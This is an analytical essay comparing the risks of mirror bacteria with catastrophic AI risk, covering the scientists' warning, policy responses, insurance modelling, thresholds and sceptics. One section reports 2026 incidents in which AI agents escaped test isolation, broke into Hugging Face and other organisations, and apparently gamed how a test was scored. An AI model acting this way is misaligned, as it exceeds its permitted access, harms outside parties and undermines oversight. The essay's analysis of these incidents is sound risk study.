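Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. In all known life, DNA consists of "right-handed" units and proteins of "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. But scientists might one day make one in a laboratory.

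Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 authors include specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. According to Think Global Health, where two of them later wrote about the warning, the group includes two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most initially doubted that the danger was serious. This makes the warning more credible, since researchers have little reason to exaggerate the risks of their own long-term goal.

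The main concern about mirror bacteria is that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A receptor that fits the normal form of a molecule often can't bind the mirror form, just as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove, so the body might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The next steps might fail too. Immune cells normally cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which then help produce antibodies. Experiments have found that mirror proteins resist being cut up and don't reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the host.

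The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria outdoors from the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis necessarily uncertain and invited other scientists to find mistakes in it.

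Researchers asked for restraint before any mirror bacteria existed because they did not think anybody could make them safe afterwards. Laboratories have accidents. Scientists could design a bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient, but somebody else could later remove the safeguard or copy the method without it. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could apply them to the whole natural world.

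Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a count of roughly 70 cases worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. If ten laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape in thirty years would be 26 per cent. Health services can usually contain an ordinary pathogen that escapes, but a mirror bacterium that became established outdoors might be impossible to remove.

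Adamala and colleagues recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for it, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make them, as the strong precautionary principle does. Sunstein objected to that principle because precautions also cause harm, but here the harm looks small. Individual mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, and the group wanted no new limits on most of that work.

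### What scientists and official bodies have done since

The World Health Organization (WHO) published questions and answers on mirror bacteria in February 2026. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the WHO considered catastrophic harm plausible, while noting that no mirror organism yet exists. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. Neither the recommendation nor the funding decisions are law. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

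Advisers differ on how quickly to go further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, because regulating the underlying technologies needs more discussion. RAND has proposed a preventive strategy for the United States, beginning with talks with other scientific powers, especially China. Its reasoning is Bostrom's argument about trial and error applied to mirror bacteria. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND thinks that adjusting policy as evidence comes in would offer little protection, because there are few reliable early warnings and the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible.

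There is probably some time to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for the US Congress, says that mirror life is not technically feasible at present. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years.

The agreement is less independent than the number of reports suggests. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), for example, records a workshop that the US National Academies held at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the original warning organise meetings. Cooper signed the warning, and Sweere works for the fund. Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who did not sign the warning, provide a more independent check. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), they applied a framework they had developed earlier for risky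 experiments on infectious agents. They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

Open dissent is rare. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where speakers discussed the risks but also presented possible benefits, such as new drugs, longer-lasting antibodies and mirror silk, with estimates of their economic value. One speaker argued that creating mirror life would significantly speed up this research. That challenges the claim that the benefits are small, but it doesn't show that the organisms would be safe.

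British science advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might help it escape the immune system but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Cooper and Sweere accept that the specialised tools of ordinary pathogens would probably fail in mirror form, but argue that a bacterium could be deadly without them if it kept growing and nothing removed it.

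Nobody knows how much of the immune system would still work against mirror bacteria. Suppose it has five parts, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. The body would have a 3 per cent chance of clearing the infection if it needed all five in sequence, and a 97 per cent chance if any one were enough. The real immune system has features of both arrangements. Cooper and Sweere consider the known evidence worrying, because two inherited conditions that each disable one major part of the immune system kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. They concede that the comparison is imperfect.

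### AI harms that nobody can list

An underwriter, who decides what an insurer will cover and at what price, could at least put the escape of a mirror bacterium on a list of hazards and try to estimate the damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can complete such a list for the most advanced AI systems.

Some researchers compare AI with medicines. When a new drug might damage the liver, regulators already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs to treat. They lack only the probability that the drug will cause it. AI is a general-purpose technology that people keep finding new uses for, and its developers can't foresee everything a system will do when millions of people use it. It might therefore cause great harm in ways that nobody has thought of.

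A standard insurance model shows why this matters. The total loss over a period *t* is

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

where N(*t*) is the number of harmful events in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the model, an insurer needs to know how often events occur and how their costs vary. An event that nobody has imagined has no entry for either, so the model in effect gives it a cost of zero. An analyst could add a category called "something else" and give it a probability of 5 per cent, but an underwriter couldn't put a price on it without some idea of the damage.

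An insurer that can't describe a loss doesn't know what premium to charge or how much capital to hold. European law doesn't solve this problem, because its 1-in-200 capital standard covers only quantifiable risks. Regulators have a similar difficulty, since they can test AI systems only for dangers that someone has thought of. For example, they can require a developer to test whether its system helps people make biological weapons, and to withdraw the system if it does.

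Carpenter and colleagues suggest a partial solution based on terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from detailed attacks that have never happened. One recent scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, time and wind direction specified. For AI, one team would write scenarios in this much detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process would gradually turn unimagined events into imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to reduce exaggerated fears too, because some frightening ideas look much less likely when somebody has to spell out every step.

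The method makes the list longer, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. The underwriters' probabilities would also be judgements, with the same weaknesses as expert forecasts of extinction. The method would still give insurers and regulators something specific to disagree about, which a general warning doesn't.

### Thresholds for harms that have not happened

Before anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, they have to decide what counts as one. The definitions in use are very different:

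| Source of the definition | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergency Response Measures* | At least dozens | Or at least billions of dollars |
| Survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland | More than 1 million | Or more than $100 billion |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | A tenth of humanity (about 800 million) within five years | Not counted |

The lowest threshold comes from *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which describes it as consistent with a California law, Senate Bill 53, and with the most serious level in China's plan for natural disasters. The second comes from a survey of 272 researchers reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would produce a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A cyberattack that killed nobody but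 did $150 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe in that survey but not in the forecasting tournament, so readers can't compare the 12 per cent with the tournament's figures.

Official reports often describe what AI would have to be able to do before a disaster became possible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A 2025 RAND report similarly found that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if AI became part of the decision to launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Both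 conclusions depend on conditions that people can monitor, so they are more useful to a planner than a bare probability.

AI developers use thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks. When a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer is supposed to strengthen protections before anyone gets hurt. In 2025, Google DeepMind's internal safety councils had to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, and an advisory group at OpenAI evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee (*All the labs AI safety plans*, 2025). Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its promise to pause (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

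Under these frameworks, each company sets the threshold, judges whether its own model has reached it, and decides what to do next. European insurers also calculate their own capital, but a public supervisor can intervene when that capital runs low, and no insurer can change the legal standard because a competitor is catching up.

### What the incidents of 2026 are evidence of

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed they were isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's own technical report, also published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and on 20 July, four days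 after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that Anthropic's agents also reached outside systems after a misconfigured safety evaluation gave them a route to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the agents had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April.

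These events could provide a base rate for small breaches if developers published how many tests they run and reported every failure. They have disclosed some failures, but the public doesn't know the number of tests. The systems also change every few months, so a breach rate may not apply to later models.

We can learn almost nothing about the rate of catastrophes from these incidents. Suppose four breaches a year each do at least $1 million of damage, and larger breaches follow a power law. A breach that does $100 billion of damage should then happen once in 2.5 billion years if the tail index is 2, once in 25,000 years if it is 1, and once in 79 years if it is 0.5. We can't tell which index is right from a handful of small incidents, and a catastrophe might have a different cause.

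They are better evidence of weaknesses in particular defences. They show that isolation can fail, that many agents can join in one unauthorised attack, and that a developer can take a week to find out. Of the three layers of defence, they revealed weaknesses in prevention and in the early part of the response, but they did not test whether people could stop an attack that kept spreading. The agents were also in a hacking test, with a task that rewarded breaking into things, so an agent that handles invoices may be much less likely to behave this way.

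The developers responded as ordinary risk managers would. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. These corrections did not prevent further trouble. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. People can learn from failures of this size, but it is unclear whether they will learn quickly enough to prevent a much larger one.

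### The developers' plans for the day after

In October 2026 news spread that AI companies were preparing for a disaster. In the original report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) writes that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, but the planning he describes mainly concerns the public and political revolt that would follow. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* instead described companies rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks banks, telecommunications, power and water, and compared this to the Pentagon's war games.

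The executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe, so much of the work is educating members of Congress. The planners assume Democrats would move fast to shut down AI. They also expect obstacles, since the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models.

OpenAI told Curi that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told her they expect a major event within six to twelve months, so people can soon check whether they were right.

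Restoring a water supply or stopping an AI system that is still running takes a different plan from one for dealing with Congress. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices, found that few leading developers have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, SecureWorld reports. Others may keep their plans private, perhaps for good security reasons, but outsiders can't check those. After Fukushima, by contrast, governments reported their reactor upgrades to one another under an international convention.

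### Sceptics on AI catastrophe

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, thinks part of the alarm comes from how people react to anything new. He told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear unfamiliar ones. They think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it is safer, and AI worries them greatly because they don't understand it or feel in control of it.

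This is a good reason to distrust the strength of one's own fear. But researchers know flying is safer because they have counted the deaths, and no such record exists for advanced AI. Unfamiliarity can also make people too relaxed because, as Bostrom argued, human fears developed in response to other dangers.

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says that if he had to worry about an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions of people, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." Past cases support him, since pandemics have killed millions many times. His comparison is a good argument against spending on AI safety at the expense of disease surveillance, but a weaker one against the fear that AI will help somebody make a virus, because those dangers overlap. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with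 research that could have made a virus more harmful.

Other sceptics question where the fear comes from. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement there began discussing AI. He told Broad and Metz that too many people now interpret every event through a story more than a decade old. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the discussion is still framed as it was before modern AI took off. An old idea can still be true, but if believers would have taken either a serious incident or a quiet year as confirmation, neither should persuade anyone else, which is a reason to make forecasts in advance.

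Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extreme scenarios "sci-fi" and thinks they help AI companies recruit. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that executives use talk of extinction to distract from the harm their products already do. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, is sceptical even of a smaller disaster. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, Notch called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

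Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so their warnings alone are weak evidence. That interest doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, gave a similar warning. But Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. A sceptic can reasonably treat this as a sign that there is no such scenario. Carpenter and colleagues would expect this difficulty when nobody can list the harms in advance. The weakness of their view is that nobody can disprove a danger that hasn't been described. Sceptics and worriers would both learn more from written scenarios that other people can criticise step by step.

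### Comparing the two hazards

Biologists understand the proposed mechanism of harm from mirror bacteria much better than anyone understands the equivalent for advanced AI. Chemists have made and studied mirror molecules for decades, and the prediction that immune receptors will mostly fail to recognise them follows from well-established chemistry. The main uncertainty is how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in a body or a forest. Researchers can name AI abilities that would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether systems will acquire those abilities, how systems would use them and what would follow. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 20 per cent, but according to Axios he also said that anybody who gives such figures is making "a wild guess".

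Researchers can run partial tests in both cases. Biologists can test how mirror molecules interact with immune cells, and they can study ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings, which creates the same mismatch in reverse. This lets them check most steps of the argument without making the organism. They can't test the last step, how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild, without releasing one.

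AI systems already exist, so researchers can test them directly and repeat the test on every new model. In a 2024 RAND exercise described by Carpenter and colleagues, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and those with an AI model did little better than those without. Such results go out of date quickly because newer models may give more help. Testing itself can also be dangerous, as it was for Hugging Face.

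The largest difference is how much society would give up by holding back. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the 38 scientists who signed the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a ban would end few careers and close no factories. Suppose a ban meant giving up £10 billion of future benefits, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people, with each life valued at £2 million. The ban would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000, so even someone who thinks the scientists are probably wrong could support it.

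Giving up advanced AI would mean losing far more, including medical advances and investment on which, as Curi notes, much of the world economy now depends. If the cost were £10 trillion, by the same calculation giving up AI would have to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 200 to be justified. Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that figure, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

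Slowing AI development would sacrifice less than giving AI up, but it is hard to arrange. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international system that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. A laboratory that decides not to make mirror bacteria gives up much less, because nobody is yet racing to make them.
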